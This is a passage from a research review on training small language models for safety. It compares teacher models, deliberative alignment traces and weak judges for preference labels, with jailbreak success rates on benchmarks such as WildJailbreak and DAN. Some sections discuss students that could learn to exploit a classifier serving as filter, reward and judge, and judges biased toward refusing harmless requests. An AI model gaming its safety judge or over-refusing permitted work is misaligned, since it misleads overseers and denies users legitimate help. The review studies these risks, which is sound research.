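| Student | ASR before training | ASR, all answers | ASR, simple refusals only |
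|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 12.5% | 13.9% | 5.9% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 5.0% | 21.6% | 12.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 5.7% | 8.3% | 4.0% |

Llama's rise with all the answers was too small to be statistically significant, but the other two rises were consistent across repeated runs. Three larger students, with 12 to 14 billion parameters, also got worse, so small size alone doesn't explain the failure.

The simple refusals came from the same teacher and made two of the three students safer than before, so a strong teacher is not harmful in itself. The effect of the careful answers is less clear. They may have taught the students to engage with dangerous subjects without teaching them where o1-mini would stop, much as Feuer and Hegde's students picked up formatting without skill. But the selection also removed about a tenth of the answers, which fitted neither group. Zhang and colleagues had used o1-mini's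 answers without filtering them, and a teacher with an ASR of 3.1% will sometimes write an unsafe one. Removing a few unsafe answers could account for part of the improvement.

Both versions of the training made the students worse at mathematics. Llama's score on school problems fell from 70.4% to 62.6% with all the answers and to 61.5% with simple refusals only. A student trained only on refusals can move a long way from its old behaviour, even though short refusals are probably close to what a chat model already writes and may each be easy to learn. Fang and colleagues avoided most of the loss in mathematics by making safety data a tenth of the mixture. As with *GR-SAP*, the measurements don't include over-refusal, which is most likely in a student trained only on refusals.

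### What the distribution gap can and cannot explain

None of these safety experiments varied the gap while holding the content of the answers constant, so they test the explanation only indirectly. One result in *GR-SAP* fits the explanation, since self-generated data worked on all four models and public data did not. But the uncleaned Llama 3 data barely helped, even though it had the smallest gap. In the multilingual study, the careful answers were presumably further from the students' own text than the simple refusals were, but their content also differed, and Zhang and colleagues did not measure the gap.

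In *Visual Self-Fulfilling Alignment*, the weakest of four teachers produced the safest student, which at first looks like strong support for using weaker teachers. The student's ASR was 35.6% before training. Data from GPT-4o-mini cut it to 12.0%, compared with 22.2% for Claude 4.5 Sonnet, 22.8% for GPT-5 and 28.8% for Gemini-3-pro. The test was small enough that chance could explain the result, but the same study provides a rough check. The researchers trained the same student twelve more times, each time on 50 images in a different visual style, and its ASR stayed between 11.2% and 13.7%. Variation that small couldn't easily produce a ten-point gap between teachers, although all twelve runs used the same pipeline.

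The cause of the difference is harder to establish. The training answers were neutral descriptions of threatening images and contained no refusals, so the student was not copying safe answers in the usual sense. The teachers' image prompts also differed: GPT-4o-mini's specified a few concrete things, such as red warning signs and surveillance cameras, while the stronger models' were vaguer or more crowded. Answer length is another confound, since GPT-4o-mini's answers averaged 659 characters and Gemini-3-pro's 2,467. The researchers accept that short answers may have taught the student to give short refusals. They reject length as the main cause because GPT-5's answers were nearly as short, at 769 characters, yet its student's ASR was almost twice that of GPT-4o-mini's student. This is a reasonable argument about GPT-5, but it does not show how much length hurt the other two. Nobody measured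 the student's loss on the answers, so the result is not evidence for the distribution gap.

The experiments support a modest version of the explanation: among teachers whose answers are about equally good, the one closer to the student will usually do less damage and often teach more. A small gap can't make up for answers that are unsafe or contain nothing new. Koh and colleagues account for this by picking the teacher with the smallest gap only if its data is more accurate than what the student would write and closer to the student than the original worked answers. For safety data, the equivalent minimum would be a teacher that answers the training requests more safely than the student does.

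### When a stronger teacher should still win

A student that can't write acceptable answers needs answers from another source. When Koh and colleagues had small models rewrite the worked answers for tool use themselves, accuracy fell to about 60%, and 8.2% of the rewrites lost their reasoning. The same problem should arise with a student that complies with most harmful requests, since it produces few safe answers to learn from. Mistral, the least safe of Fang and colleagues' four models, was the only one that did better on outside data, giving 12.8% harmful answers after training with Aegis and 13.7% after training with its own data. The difference is small but in the expected direction. *Dual-Adversarial Safety Alignment* found that much stronger teachers beat self-generated data, which also fits, because those teachers had to explain how an attack worked, and a small student may not be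 able to do that.

The benefit of a stronger teacher also depends on the type of request. Almost any chat model can write a one-sentence refusal, so a frontier teacher has little to add there. But a good answer to a question about which medicines are dangerous together needs accurate medical knowledge and a sense of what the person is likely to do with the information. A weak teacher may get the facts wrong or refuse. A stronger one should write better answers, but careful answers of this kind went wrong in the multilingual study, so a developer would need to check that the student learns the judgement as well as the tone.

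A developer may be able to combine a strong teacher with one that is similar to the student. In Koh and colleagues' chemistry data, GPT-4o wrote worked answers, which Qwen2.5 teachers then reworded. Students trained on GPT-4o's own versions averaged 63.5, compared with 66.8 for students trained on Qwen2.5-7B's rewrites and about 47 for students trained on answers Qwen2.5-7B wrote without seeing GPT-4o's. Most of the gain came from the stronger model's knowledge, and the weaker model added a few points by making that knowledge easier for the students to learn. Safety answers might be produced the same way, with a frontier model supplying the content of the response to a difficult request and a small relative of the student wording it. The main risk is that the small model drops a warning or adds a dangerous detail while rewording, which a check on the final answer, as used for chemistry, would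 not catch.

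## Safety reasoning written by small open models

Deliberative alignment, which OpenAI introduced in 2024, trains a student model to reproduce a teacher's safety reasoning as well as its answers. The teacher reasons about a written safety policy before it answers, so the training text includes the grounds for treating an answer as safe, which the answer alone would leave out. OpenAI relied on private data and expensive reinforcement learning, but academic groups have since rebuilt the method with open-weight teachers, some as small as 1.5 billion parameters.

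### From policy to training record

A classifier model assigns each request to a category. For example, it assigns a request for help hacking into a neighbour's wifi to illicit or criminal behaviour. Each category has a short policy with an objective and a few rules. The policy for that category requires a refusal when a user wants instructions for a crime, but allows a historical account of how famous hackers worked.

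Given the policy, the teacher writes a reasoning trace c and an answer a. Pathmanathan and Huang prompted the teacher to cite the parts of the policy that apply and decide whether to refuse, give a safe partial answer or comply.

After a filter has removed harmful answers, the developer deletes the policy. If x is the request and π the policy, the teacher drew its text from p_T(c, a | x, π), but SFT trains the student to minimise

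$$-\log p_\theta(c,a\mid x)=-\log p_\theta(c\mid x)-\log p_\theta(a\mid x,c).$$

Leaving out the policy π saves the tokens that a long policy would take up in every conversation. The reasoning trace is usually much longer than the answer, so the model learns mostly to imitate the teacher's reasoning. Some developers add reinforcement learning afterwards.

### A thousand records from a strong teacher

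The studies of small teachers share a set of requests from *STAR-1* (Wang, Tu and colleagues, 2025). They gathered 529,816 harmful requests from 18 sources and removed near-duplicates, leaving 40,961, which later researchers call STAR-41K. Their own teacher was DeepSeek-R1, one of the strongest open-weight reasoning models of the time. They had GPT-4o score each record out of 10 for safety, for use of the right policy rules and for sound reasoning. Only 2,368 records, about 6%, got full scores on all three. They then thinned out the most common sources and categories to leave 1,000 records, the STAR-1 dataset.

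After training on those 1,000 records, five reasoning models of 1.5 to 32 billion parameters gave safe answers 90% to 96% of the time, an average gain of 40 percentage points. Their average score on five reasoning tests fell by only 1.1 points. The two smallest models were 11.9 points less safe when trained on 1,000 records from the same teacher that had received middling scores, so strict selection accounted for part of the gain. The studies of small teachers filtered out only harmful answers, so they don't show how well training on the best 6% of a small teacher's records would work.

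### Seven teachers and six students

Pathmanathan and Huang had seven smaller open-weight reasoning models write traces for the STAR-41K requests. Six of them are Qwen and Llama models that DeepSeek distilled from R1 by training them on its output, so even the smallest of these had learned from a strong teacher. The seventh is QwQ-32B, a reasoning model from the developers of Qwen. The students were chat models without reasoning training.

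The researchers tested each student on 1,405 jailbreaks shared online (the DAN set), 2,000 from WildJailbreak and 313 plainly harmful requests from StrongReject. They measured utility with school mathematics and with multiple-choice questions in eight subjects. The table shows results averaged over the six students.

| Teacher | ASR, DAN | ASR, WildJailbreak | ASR, StrongReject | Mathematics | Knowledge |
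|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 20.4% | 20.2% | 13.6% | 23.8% | 25.4% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 23.8% | 20.7% | 17.3% | 44.0% | 40.7% |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 22.1% | 20.8% | 15.4% | 39.2% | 32.9% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 24.3% | 23.4% | 16.6% | 46.9% | 39.7% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 26.4% | 24.8% | 18.1% | 48.5% | 40.9% |
| R1-Distill-Llama-70B | 25.0% | 24.7% | 22.7% | 44.9% | 38.9% |
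| QwQ-32B | 38.5% | 43.2% | 41.5% | 27.5% | 38.9% |

On average, smaller teachers produced safer students, even though larger teachers gave fewer harmful answers themselves. Students trained with the smallest teacher had the lowest average ASR on all three benchmarks. But much of this trend comes from one student, as the separate results on WildJailbreak show. The columns give each student's ASR in per cent before training and after training with each teacher.

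| Student | Before | Qwen-1.5B | Qwen-7B | Llama-8B | Qwen-14B | Qwen-32B | Llama-70B | QwQ-32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 48.1 | 14.4 | 16.4 | 11.6 | 14.0 | 15.4 | 13.7 | 37.6 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 18.7 | 20.0 | 21.4 | 11.0 | 44.1 | 25.6 | 47.3 | 20.4 |
| Gemma-3-1B | not given | 18.2 | 24.3 | 41.0 | 20.8 | 27.2 | 20.3 | 44.3 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 51.1 | 26.4 | 21.9 | 26.5 | 20.8 | 24.0 | 18.8 | 67.3 |
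| Qwen2.5-7B | 24.8 | 20.0 | 22.4 | 25.0 | 25.1 | 35.5 | 28.6 | 35.5 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 35.4 | 22.2 | 17.8 | 9.8 | 15.4 | 21.0 | 19.3 | 54.2 |

The Llama student did very badly with the 14- and 70-billion-parameter teachers. Without the Llama student, the average attack success rate across the three benchmarks is between 17.8% and 22.5% for all six distilled teachers, and it doesn't consistently rise or fall with teacher size. This supports Pathmanathan and Huang's claim that neither a teacher's size nor its capability predicts how safe the student will be.

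Whether the teacher and student belong to the same model family doesn't predict the student's safety either. The 8-billion-parameter Llama teacher was the only one that made the Llama student safer on all three benchmarks, but the 70-billion one, also a Llama, more than doubled that student's ASR on WildJailbreak. The 8-billion teacher was also the best for the largest Qwen student but the worst of the distilled teachers for Gemma. QwQ-32B and R1-Distill-Qwen-32B are the same size and were trained from the same base model, yet QwQ's students were far less safe. Pathmanathan and Huang do not explain why, but they limited answers to 2,048 tokens, so students that had learned to write very long traces may have reached the limit before refusing. A developer can't avoid such failures by checking how safe the teacher is, and has to train a student and test it.

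### The disagreement with EASE

Five months earlier, in November 2025, *EASE* (Shi, Wang and colleagues) had reported that smaller reasoning teachers work better for small students. Pathmanathan and Huang cite this as the finding that theirs contradicts. Shi and colleagues trained one student, Qwen2.5-1.5B, on 10,000 of the STAR-41K requests with traces from different teachers, and tested it on 250 requests from WildJailbreak. Reasoning models were better teachers than ordinary chat models told to think step by step. Among the reasoning models, the smaller ones did better, and Shi and colleagues suggest this is probably because a small student can't follow very complex reasoning. They also found a lower limit on teacher size. The 7-billion-parameter distilled model sometimes answered harmfully, and its data produced a worse student even after a filter had removed those answers. They chose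 the 14-billion-parameter model as their teacher.

Both groups used the same 1.5-billion-parameter student, so the later results are a fairly direct check of the earlier finding. With the Qwen teachers of 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters, the student's ASR on WildJailbreak was 21.9%, 20.8% and 24.0%, the order Shi and colleagues describe. The 70-billion-parameter Llama teacher does not fit this order, since it gave the lowest ASR, 18.8%. On DAN, the 70-billion teacher was again the best, and the 14-billion one was slightly worse than the 7-billion one. The earlier finding may therefore hold for some teachers on one benchmark, but it isn't a general rule about size. Gaps of one to three points would also be hard to detect with 250 requests, since the standard error at an ASR of 20% is about 2.5 points.

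The lower limit on teacher size looks doubtful for safety, because the 1.5-billion-parameter teacher is far below it and its students were about as safe as any others. The teacher's weakness lowered their utility instead.

Combining numbers from the two studies would be a mistake. For Qwen2.5-1.5B before any safety training, Shi and colleagues measured an attack success rate of 8.4% on DAN, while Pathmanathan and Huang measured 41.9% with the same number of prompts and apparently the same judge. Their sampling settings differed only slightly, which hardly explains a fivefold gap.

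### What small teachers cost in utility

The 14-billion-parameter student lost 48–57% of its utility with the smallest teacher. It scored 44.2% in mathematics and 27.4% on the knowledge questions, where guessing among four options would give 25%. With traces from the 32-billion-parameter distilled teacher, it scored 87.1% and 75.3%. The 7-billion student scored 24.0% in mathematics with the smallest teacher and 76.7% with the 32-billion one. The half-billion student scored between 10.6% and 17.3% with every distilled teacher, and its scores did not follow teacher size. A weak teacher therefore does the most damage to the most capable students. The training requests were about harm, not mathematics, so the students probably learned a poorer way of reasoning and used it everywhere, rather than copying wrong sums.

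Some of the loss may be in the form of the answers, since Qwen2.5-1.5B scored only 12.6% on the knowledge questions after training with the smallest teacher, half of what guessing would give. This suggests that many of its answers contained no readable choice. Pathmanathan and Huang then gave this student reinforcement learning with a reward for safe answers, and its score rose to 40.9%. A reward for safety can't teach anatomy or econometrics, so the student must still have had much of the knowledge. (Their tables don't show whether mathematics recovered too, because the scores after reinforcement learning are identical to the earlier ones in all twelve pairs, probably through a copying error.)

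A student's scores also depend on how it is trained and tested. After the full EASE training with the 14-billion-parameter teacher, Qwen2.5-1.5B scored 64.3% in mathematics and 57.7% in general knowledge in Shi and colleagues' tests, both within half a point of its scores before training. In the later study, the same student scored 45.9% and 35.1% with the same teacher. Shi and colleagues used fewer harmful requests, mixed in answers to ordinary ones and ran a standard testing package. The later study compared all its teachers under the same conditions, so the gap it found between small and large teachers is real, but a different setup might shrink it.

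Over-refusal could distort both sides of the comparison. STAR-41K contains only requests from the eight categories of harm, so the students saw no harmless requests in safety training. Wang and colleagues found the effect of this on XSTest, a set of harmless requests that look harmful, where two of their students answered only 68.9%. Adding up to 915 harmless requests of this kind to the training data, with traces from R1, raised the figure to 78.1% but lowered the share of safe answers on the safety benchmarks from 94.0% to 90.3%. Pathmanathan and Huang did not measure over-refusal. A student that refuses nearly everything, or can no longer write a competent answer, would also have a low ASR, which may partly explain why the smallest teacher looks so good on safety.

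### One classifier as filter, judge and reward

Pathmanathan and Huang used Llama Guard to filter the records, provide the reward in reinforcement learning, and judge the students. If one teacher writes more harmful answers that the classifier misses than the others do, its students will look safer than they are, which would distort the ranking of teachers. Reinforcement learning could make this worse by rewarding the student for those answers. A classifier that wrongly flags careful discussion of a sensitive subject favors bland refusals, because it removes the discussion from the training data and then counts it as harm in the test.

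Filters can also miss dangerous content in the reasoning trace. Shi and colleagues used Llama Guard as both filter and judge, but applied the filter only to the final answer, so a trace that contained dangerous details before a refusal could stay in the data. Wang and colleagues used GPT-4o to assess the trace as well as the answer.

Two results suggest that the shared classifier did not create the main safety gains. If students were learning to exploit Llama Guard, reinforcement learning against it should have sharply lowered the measured attack success rate. But the average rate on WildJailbreak rose from 21.8% to 23.2% over the twelve pairs that Pathmanathan and Huang trained this way. Wang and colleagues also filtered with a different model and still found large gains with Llama Guard as the judge. Neither result rules out that the classifier affected the ranking of the teachers, where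 the differences are smaller.

### Unsafe answers that come from the student

Pathmanathan and Huang sampled eight answers to each test request and found that when a student gave at least one unsafe answer, often more than half of its answers to that request were safe. For example, Qwen2.5-1.5B, trained on traces from the 8-billion-parameter Llama teacher, was given a request, presented as science fiction, for ways to make a virus deadlier. In one sample it refused. In another it checked the request against the policy on harassment and hate, found no hate speech and complied. The student had learned to reason about policies as its teacher did, but it did not reliably choose the right policy.

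To find where the unsafe answers came from, the researchers compared each trained student with the same model before this training, which they call the base model. For an answer of L tokens, counting the request, they averaged the divergence between the two models' predictions:

$$\bar D=\frac{1}{L}\sum_{l=1}^{L}D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p_{\text{trained}}(\cdot\mid t_{<l})\,\big\|\,p_{\text{base}}(\cdot\mid t_{<l})\big).$$

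Here t_{<l} is the text before token l. Unsafe answers had a lower average, so the trained student was behaving more like the base model when it wrote them. Safe and unsafe answers separated more clearly when the researchers measured the angle between the two models' internal vectors for the last token. Unsafe answers were again closer to the base model.

This also provides a way to choose between answers. The student writes eight, and the system returns the one whose internal vector differs most from the base model's. This cut the attack success rate (ASR) by a relative average of 28.2% on DAN, 31.3% on WildJailbreak and 35.4% on StrongReject. On WildJailbreak, it lowered the students' average ASR with all seven teachers. The benefit persisted after reinforcement learning. Choosing the answer the student was most certain of raised ASR by 46–87%. The old behaviour thus survives whichever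 teacher writes the traces. This is plausible because supervised fine-tuning (SFT) raises the probability of the teacher's text and never shows the student an unsafe answer marked as wrong.

The evidence is still correlational. The measure may partly detect style rather than the origin of the harm, because a refusal in the teacher's style is bound to differ from what the base model would write, while a long compliant answer resembles it. The base model is also a source of good answers, and the same selection lowered mathematics scores by 7.6% and knowledge scores by 11.4%. The selection also failed for some teacher-student pairs. With the 8-billion-parameter Llama teacher, it raised the 7-billion-parameter Qwen student's attack success rate on WildJailbreak from 25.0% to 34.7%.

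### When a chat model benefits from traces

The traces may not help if the student is an ordinary chat model. When Wang and colleagues removed the traces from the training data, reasoning models ended up 18.5 points less safe than with the full records, but chat models gained 14.3 points over their starting level instead of 10.7. Shi and colleagues found the opposite for their three chat models. Training on traces and answers gave a lower attack success rate on WildJailbreak than training on refusals alone, although the difference for one model was small (11.1% against 12.7%).

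The two groups even disagree about whether traces help the same student, Qwen2.5-1.5B. With traces, its ASR on WildJailbreak was about 10% in one study and 12% in the other. Without them, it was 7% for Wang and colleagues and 23% for Shi and colleagues, so the difference comes mostly from the data without traces. Wang and colleagues used 1,000 answers from a strong teacher that had passed a strict filter, and these may have been good enough to work without traces. If so, traces matter more when the answers are ordinary, as a small teacher's usually are, but neither group tested this.

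Traces also make a student slower. After deliberative alignment, Qwen2.5-1.5B averaged 317 tokens on simple sentence-completion questions, up from 29. One student, given a sentence about children bringing out dessert to complete, reasoned about whether the sentence's wording might be discriminatory. To reduce this extra reasoning, Shi and colleagues added a second stage of training. It combined the teacher's traces for 1,500 jailbreaks from WildJailbreak's training set that the original student had answered harmfully with direct refusals of 1,000 plainly harmful requests and direct answers to 1,750 ordinary ones.

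The three students then reasoned about 78–81% of the WildJailbreak test requests and none of the ordinary questions. Qwen2.5-1.5B averaged 31 tokens on the sentence-completion questions, compared with 317 after ordinary deliberative alignment, and its attack success rate (ASR) on WildJailbreak was 6.9%, compared with 11.7%. Shi and colleagues attribute the added safety to using a smaller teacher, but the student had also been trained on WildJailbreak's jailbreak tactics. On DAN, which it had not been trained on, its ASR was 3.5%, slightly higher than the 2.2% after ordinary deliberative alignment.

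## Weak models as judges of which answer is safer

A judge has less to do than a teacher that writes. Given two answers to the request for help hacking into a neighbour's wifi, it only has to mark one as better. The student then trains on the marked pair, usually by DPO. The answers can come from any model, so the judge's own wording doesn't have to reach the student, and a small judge can't teach clumsy reasoning the way small models that wrote reasoning traces did. It can still pass on its mistakes about which answer is better.

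### How a student can outperform its labels

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, studied weak supervision at OpenAI as a stand-in for a future problem, in which people have to supervise models more capable than themselves. They fine-tuned a small model on correct labels and had it label new examples. They then trained a much larger model from the GPT-4 family on those labels, mistakes included. Another copy of the large model trained on correct labels, as a ceiling. EleutherAI, a research group that has run similar experiments, writes the measure of success as

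$$\mathrm{PGR}=\frac{\text{student}-\text{weak}}{\text{ceiling}-\text{weak}},$$

where PGR stands for performance gap recovered. If the weak model scores 60%, the ceiling 80% and the student 70%, the PGR is 0.5. A student that copied its supervisor perfectly would get 0.

On 22 language tasks, students trained on a weaker model's labels almost always outperformed that model. GPT-4 trained on labels from a GPT-2-level model typically recovered about half of the performance gap between the two. The task closest to safety judging was predicting which of two ChatGPT answers people preferred, and students usually recovered only about 10% of the gap on that task.

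A student can be more accurate than its labels for two reasons. First, a large model has already learned much of what the task requires in pretraining, so the labels mainly have to indicate which task is wanted. Second, the student can't learn to copy errors that it can't predict. Burns and colleagues tested the second reason by making sets of labels that were equally accurate but wrong in different ways. When the errors came from a simpler classifier that the student could easily imitate, the student did little better than its labels. When the errors were random, it did much better, because they had no pattern to learn.

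Errors from a real weak model lie somewhere in between. Larger students agreed with their supervisors' errors less often than smaller ones did. But when the student was far more capable than its supervisor, its accuracy at predicting human preferences often rose and then fell during the first pass through the data, apparently because it had begun to learn the supervisor's errors. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) similarly argues from theory that too much training on weak labels makes a student overfit to them.

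### A judge with 125 million parameters

Tao and Li (2024), in *Your Weak LLM Is Secretly a Strong Teacher for Alignment*, applied the idea to chat models. Their main dataset was HH-RLHF, a public collection from Anthropic in which crowdworkers chose the more helpful or more harmless of two answers. They split it in two and trained a small model, OPT-125M, on the human labels in one part, by SFT on the preferred answers and then by DPO. For the other part they hid the human labels and scored each answer y to a request x by

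$$r_w(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi_w(y\mid x)}{\pi_w^{\mathrm{SFT}}(y\mid x)},$$

where π_w is the judge after DPO, π_w^SFT is the same model before it, and β is a constant. The score is high if DPO made the answer more probable. The judge's choice is the answer with the higher score.

One copy of the student was trained on the judge's labels and another on the human labels for the same pairs. A separate reward model then scored each copy's answers. The table shows the average scores with three different judges.

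| Source of labels | OPT-1.3B student | Mistral-7B student |
|---|---|---|
| People | 4.63 | 7.19 |
| OPT-125M | 4.84 | 7.90 |
| GPT-Neo-125M | 4.55 | 7.27 |
| Pythia-160M | 4.87 | 8.01 |

Tao and Li conclude that a weak judge can match or even exceed human feedback. There is good evidence that it can match human feedback but weaker evidence that it can exceed it, at least with the smaller student. Over five random splits of the data, that student averaged 4.81 with the judge's labels and 4.67 with human ones, with variances of 0.12 and 0.14, so the difference is smaller than its standard error. For five different students, GPT-4 compared answers to 100 requests from a copy trained on the judge's labels and a copy trained on human labels, and each copy won about half the time.

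Judges with 125 million, 1.3 billion and 8 billion parameters, all trained in the same way, produced students of nearly equal quality. GPT-4 was sometimes a worse judge than OPT-125M, but Tao and Li only prompted GPT-4, while OPT-125M had learned from thousands of human labels on the same kind of data. The comparison is therefore better evidence for the value of those labels than for the effect of size. In *Constitutional AI*, larger models were better at picking the less harmful answer, but they hadn't trained on human labels for harm, so the findings needn't conflict. Capability probably matters more for a judge that works from instructions than for one that has learned from examples.

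OPT-125M agreed with people on only 60.6% of the pairs, compared with 50% expected by chance. To find out why its labels were still so useful, Tao and Li trained the 1.3-billion-parameter student separately on the labels that matched the human ones and on those that contradicted them. They then repeated the test with human labels, flipping enough at random to produce the same rate of agreement. Before training, the student scored about 2.2.

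| Training pairs | OPT-125M's labels | Human labels with random flips |
|---|---|---|
| All pairs | 4.84 | 3.91 |
| Only labels that match people's | 4.78 | 4.57 |
| Only labels that contradict people's | 4.01 | 1.53 |

The student improved greatly when trained on OPT-125M's labels that contradicted people's, but random contradictions made it worse than it was at the start. This seems to be because OPT-125M disagreed with people mostly about pairs in which neither answer was clearly better. The reward model scored OPT-125M's choice higher in 44.3% of the disagreements. When GPT-4 judged the same pair ten times, its answers were also less consistent on these pairs than on the others.

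These figures don't establish that the judge was right and the crowdworkers wrong, because a reward model is also a language model and may share some of a small judge's preferences, for instance in length or tone.

### What random errors cost

A short calculation shows what label errors would cost if they were independent of everything else. When DPO begins, the student is identical to the reference model that DPO compares it with, and a correctly labelled pair pushes its parameters in the direction

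$$g=\tfrac{\beta}{2}\big[\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y^+\mid x)-\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y^-\mid x)\big],$$

where y⁺ is the better answer and y⁻ the worse one. Swapping the labels turns g into −g. If each label is right with probability p, the average push is

$$p\,g-(1-p)\,g=(2p-1)\,g.$$

With p = 0.7 the signal shrinks to 0.4 of its full size. The random variation from pair to pair stays about the same, and averaging over n pairs reduces it by a factor of √n. To get as clear a signal as m perfect labels would give, a developer therefore needs

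$$n=\frac{m}{(2p-1)^2}$$

pairs. For p = 0.7 this is m/0.16, or 6.25 times as many, so 62,500 of the judge's labels do the work of 10,000 perfect ones. The result is exact only for the first step of training, but it gives the right scale. When a judge's labels are cheap and unlabelled pairs are plentiful, a developer may well accept the exchange.

At OPT-125M's agreement rate of 60.6%, the formula predicts that about 22 times as many pairs are needed and that only 21% of the signal survives. Tao and Li's data suggest that far more survived. The chosen answer beat the rejected one by an average of 1.52 on the reward model's scale under the human labels and by 1.23 under the judge's labels, or 81% as much. The average difference was 2.27 where the judge agreed with people and only 0.36 where it disagreed. The judge's errors depended on the pair, which helped here because they tended to fall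 on similar answers, where a wrong label removes little of the signal.

### Weighting labels by the judge's confidence

If a judge's errors fall mostly on close pairs, and if it is also less sure about those pairs, a developer can make them count for less. Afzali, Jeon and Brbić (2026), in *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger*, built a method on this. They replaced the judge's output layer with one that gives each answer a single score s, and trained the judge on 30% of the human-labelled pairs. The probability that people prefer one answer to another is then estimated as σ of the difference in scores, where σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. For the answer with the higher score, s⁺, and the other, s⁻, the weight is

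$$C=2\,\big(\sigma(s^+-s^-)-0.5\big),$$

and the student minimises the average of C times the usual DPO loss. A score difference of 2 gives σ = 0.88 and a weight of 0.76. A difference of 0.1 gives a weight of only 0.05, so the first pair counts about fifteen times as much.

The formula closely fits the calculation above. If σ equals the probability p that the label is right, C equals 2p − 1, the share of the signal that survives in that pair. Suppose a judge is right 90% of the time on half the pairs and 50% of the time on the other half, or 70% overall. With equal weights, the student needs 6.25 times as many pairs as with perfect labels. Weighting by C ignores the uncertain half, and the student then needs about 3.1 times as many pairs as with perfect labels.

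Afzali and colleagues measured how often a reward model preferred the student's answer after preference training to its answer before. They used three datasets, three training losses and two judge-student pairs, with students of 13 and 14 billion parameters. The average was 65.8% with human labels, 65.7% with Tao and Li's method and 69.1% with confidence weights. Afzali and colleagues describe the gain as about 5%, which is a relative increase equal to a little over 3 percentage points.

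Not all of that gain comes from the weights, because the judges also differed. In these tests, the new way of training OPT-125M raised its agreement with people on HH-RLHF to 63.8%, while Tao and Li's procedure reached only 52.1%, well below the 60.6% they had reported. A fairer comparison uses the new judge both with and without weights. On the harmlessness part of HH-RLHF, the weights raised the result from 67.4% to 72.9% for a 1.3-billion-parameter OPT student and from 66.9% to 72.0% for a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 student. Keeping only the 30% of pairs about which the judge was most confident gave 72.3% and 70.6%, so most of the improvement comes from ignoring the doubtful labels. Each result comes from a single training run, and scores often varied by two to four points between parts of the test set, so the fact that most of the comparisons favour the weights is more convincing than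 any one of them.

The method depends on the judge being calibrated, so that choices it makes with 90% confidence are right 90% of the time. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* also finds that poor calibration in the weak model limits the student. Afzali and colleagues call their weight well calibrated because it lies between 0 and 1, but that range doesn't show that it is calibrated. In one of their examples, a user wants to get away with not paying taxes, and both answers point the user to a download. The judge gave its choice a weight of 0.9999, but people had chosen the other answer.

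The judge also failed when it had to compare new answers that the student wrote during training. A 3-billion-parameter student trained this way scored 55.1% on HH-RLHF, compared with 85.3% when a ready-made reward model did the judging. Both judges had about half a billion parameters, so size was not the problem. Afzali and colleagues attribute the failure to the difference between the new answers and the fixed set the judge was trained on.

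### A judge that always prefers refusals

Systematic errors can be much worse than the calculation suggests. Suppose 1,000 pairs each contain one refusal and one helpful answer. In 700 pairs the request is harmful, so the refusal is better. In the other 300 the request is harmless, such as how to secure one's own wifi, and the helpful answer is better. A judge that always picks the refusal is right 70% of the time, so p = 0.7. The formula then implies that 6.25 times as many pairs will make up for the judge's errors.

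If a judge always prefers the refusal, collecting more data won't average out its errors. Its probability p of picking the safer answer is 1 on harmful requests and 0 on harmless ones, so the training signal, which is proportional to 2p − 1, has full strength on the first and is exactly reversed on the second. Out of 6,250 pairs, 1,875 train the student to refuse harmless requests and none train it to answer them. More pairs only make the student more confident in refusing. The errors are also easy to learn, since "refuse" is a simpler rule than "refuse if the request is harmful". Burns and colleagues found something similar when they put all the label errors on the longest inputs. Students learned those errors much faster than they learned the errors of a real weak model.

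If a weak judge is strongly biased toward refusals, weighting or filtering its labels by confidence wouldn't remove the resulting errors, because the judge makes them with high confidence.

Anthropic collected HH-RLHF for its earlier, evasive assistant, so a judge trained on those crowdworkers' choices could learn to prefer refusals. Nobody in these studies checked for this, but Afzali and colleagues showed that a slant in the judge's training data reaches the student. They trained judges on different mixtures of helpfulness and harmlessness pairs and had each label the same balanced set. Compared with an even mixture, a judge trained on 80% harmlessness pairs made the student 1.1 points better on harmlessness and 3.1 points worse on helpfulness. The opposite mixture lowered harmlessness by 4.4 points and raised helpfulness by 3.5. They also deliberately mislabelled some harmful answers as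 preferred. Raising the share of such pairs from 5% to 20% lowered the student's harmlessness score from 69.3% to 65.1% with confidence weights and from 70.1% to 62.2% with Tao and Li's method.

So an overall agreement rate can't show whether a judge is fit for safety data. A developer would learn more by having people label a few hundred pairs and measuring the judge's agreement with those labels separately for harmful requests and for harmless requests that resemble them. The judge in the example would score 100% on one group and 0% on the other.

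### Evidence on harmlessness, and the age of the students

Most of this research is about general preference. Burns and colleagues tested language tasks, chess puzzles and preferences between ChatGPT answers. Tao and Li trained on helpfulness and harmlessness together and did not report harmlessness separately. Their other dataset was about summarising Reddit posts.

Afzali and colleagues report the only separate harmlessness results. Their students did better with a weak judge, which had needed only 30% of the human labels, than with human labels for the whole dataset: 72.9% against 69.2% for the 1.3-billion-parameter OPT student, and 72.0% against 65.7% for the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 student. Judge size made only a modest difference here too. Increasing a Qwen2.5 judge from 0.5 to 7 billion parameters raised its agreement with people on harmlessness from 63.5% to 67.1%. The student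 scores reflect a reward model's preferences rather than ASR, so a student that refused more of everything might score well if the reward model favored refusals. Neither Tao and Li nor Afzali and colleagues tested their students on jailbreaks or measured over-refusal.

The students are also old. Tao and Li used OPT models from 2022, along with Llama 2, Mistral-7B and Gemma-7B from 2023 and early 2024. Afzali and colleagues published in 2026 but used OPT, as well as Qwen2.5 and one Llama 3.1 model from 2024. Many of these students began as plain pretrained models with little or no safety training, so they could learn a lot even from rough labels.

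A chat model that already refuses plainly harmful requests has less to gain from confidence-weighted labels. The Llama 3.1 student, which Meta had already tuned as an assistant, scored 60.6% on harmlessness with human labels and 63.1% with confidence-weighted ones, a smaller gain than either student above. Such a model probably has only close cases left to learn, such as how much detail to give when asked about dangerous drug combinations. A small judge is least reliable on those pairs, and confidence weighting would largely remove them from the training signal.

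## Whose answers belong in a preference pair

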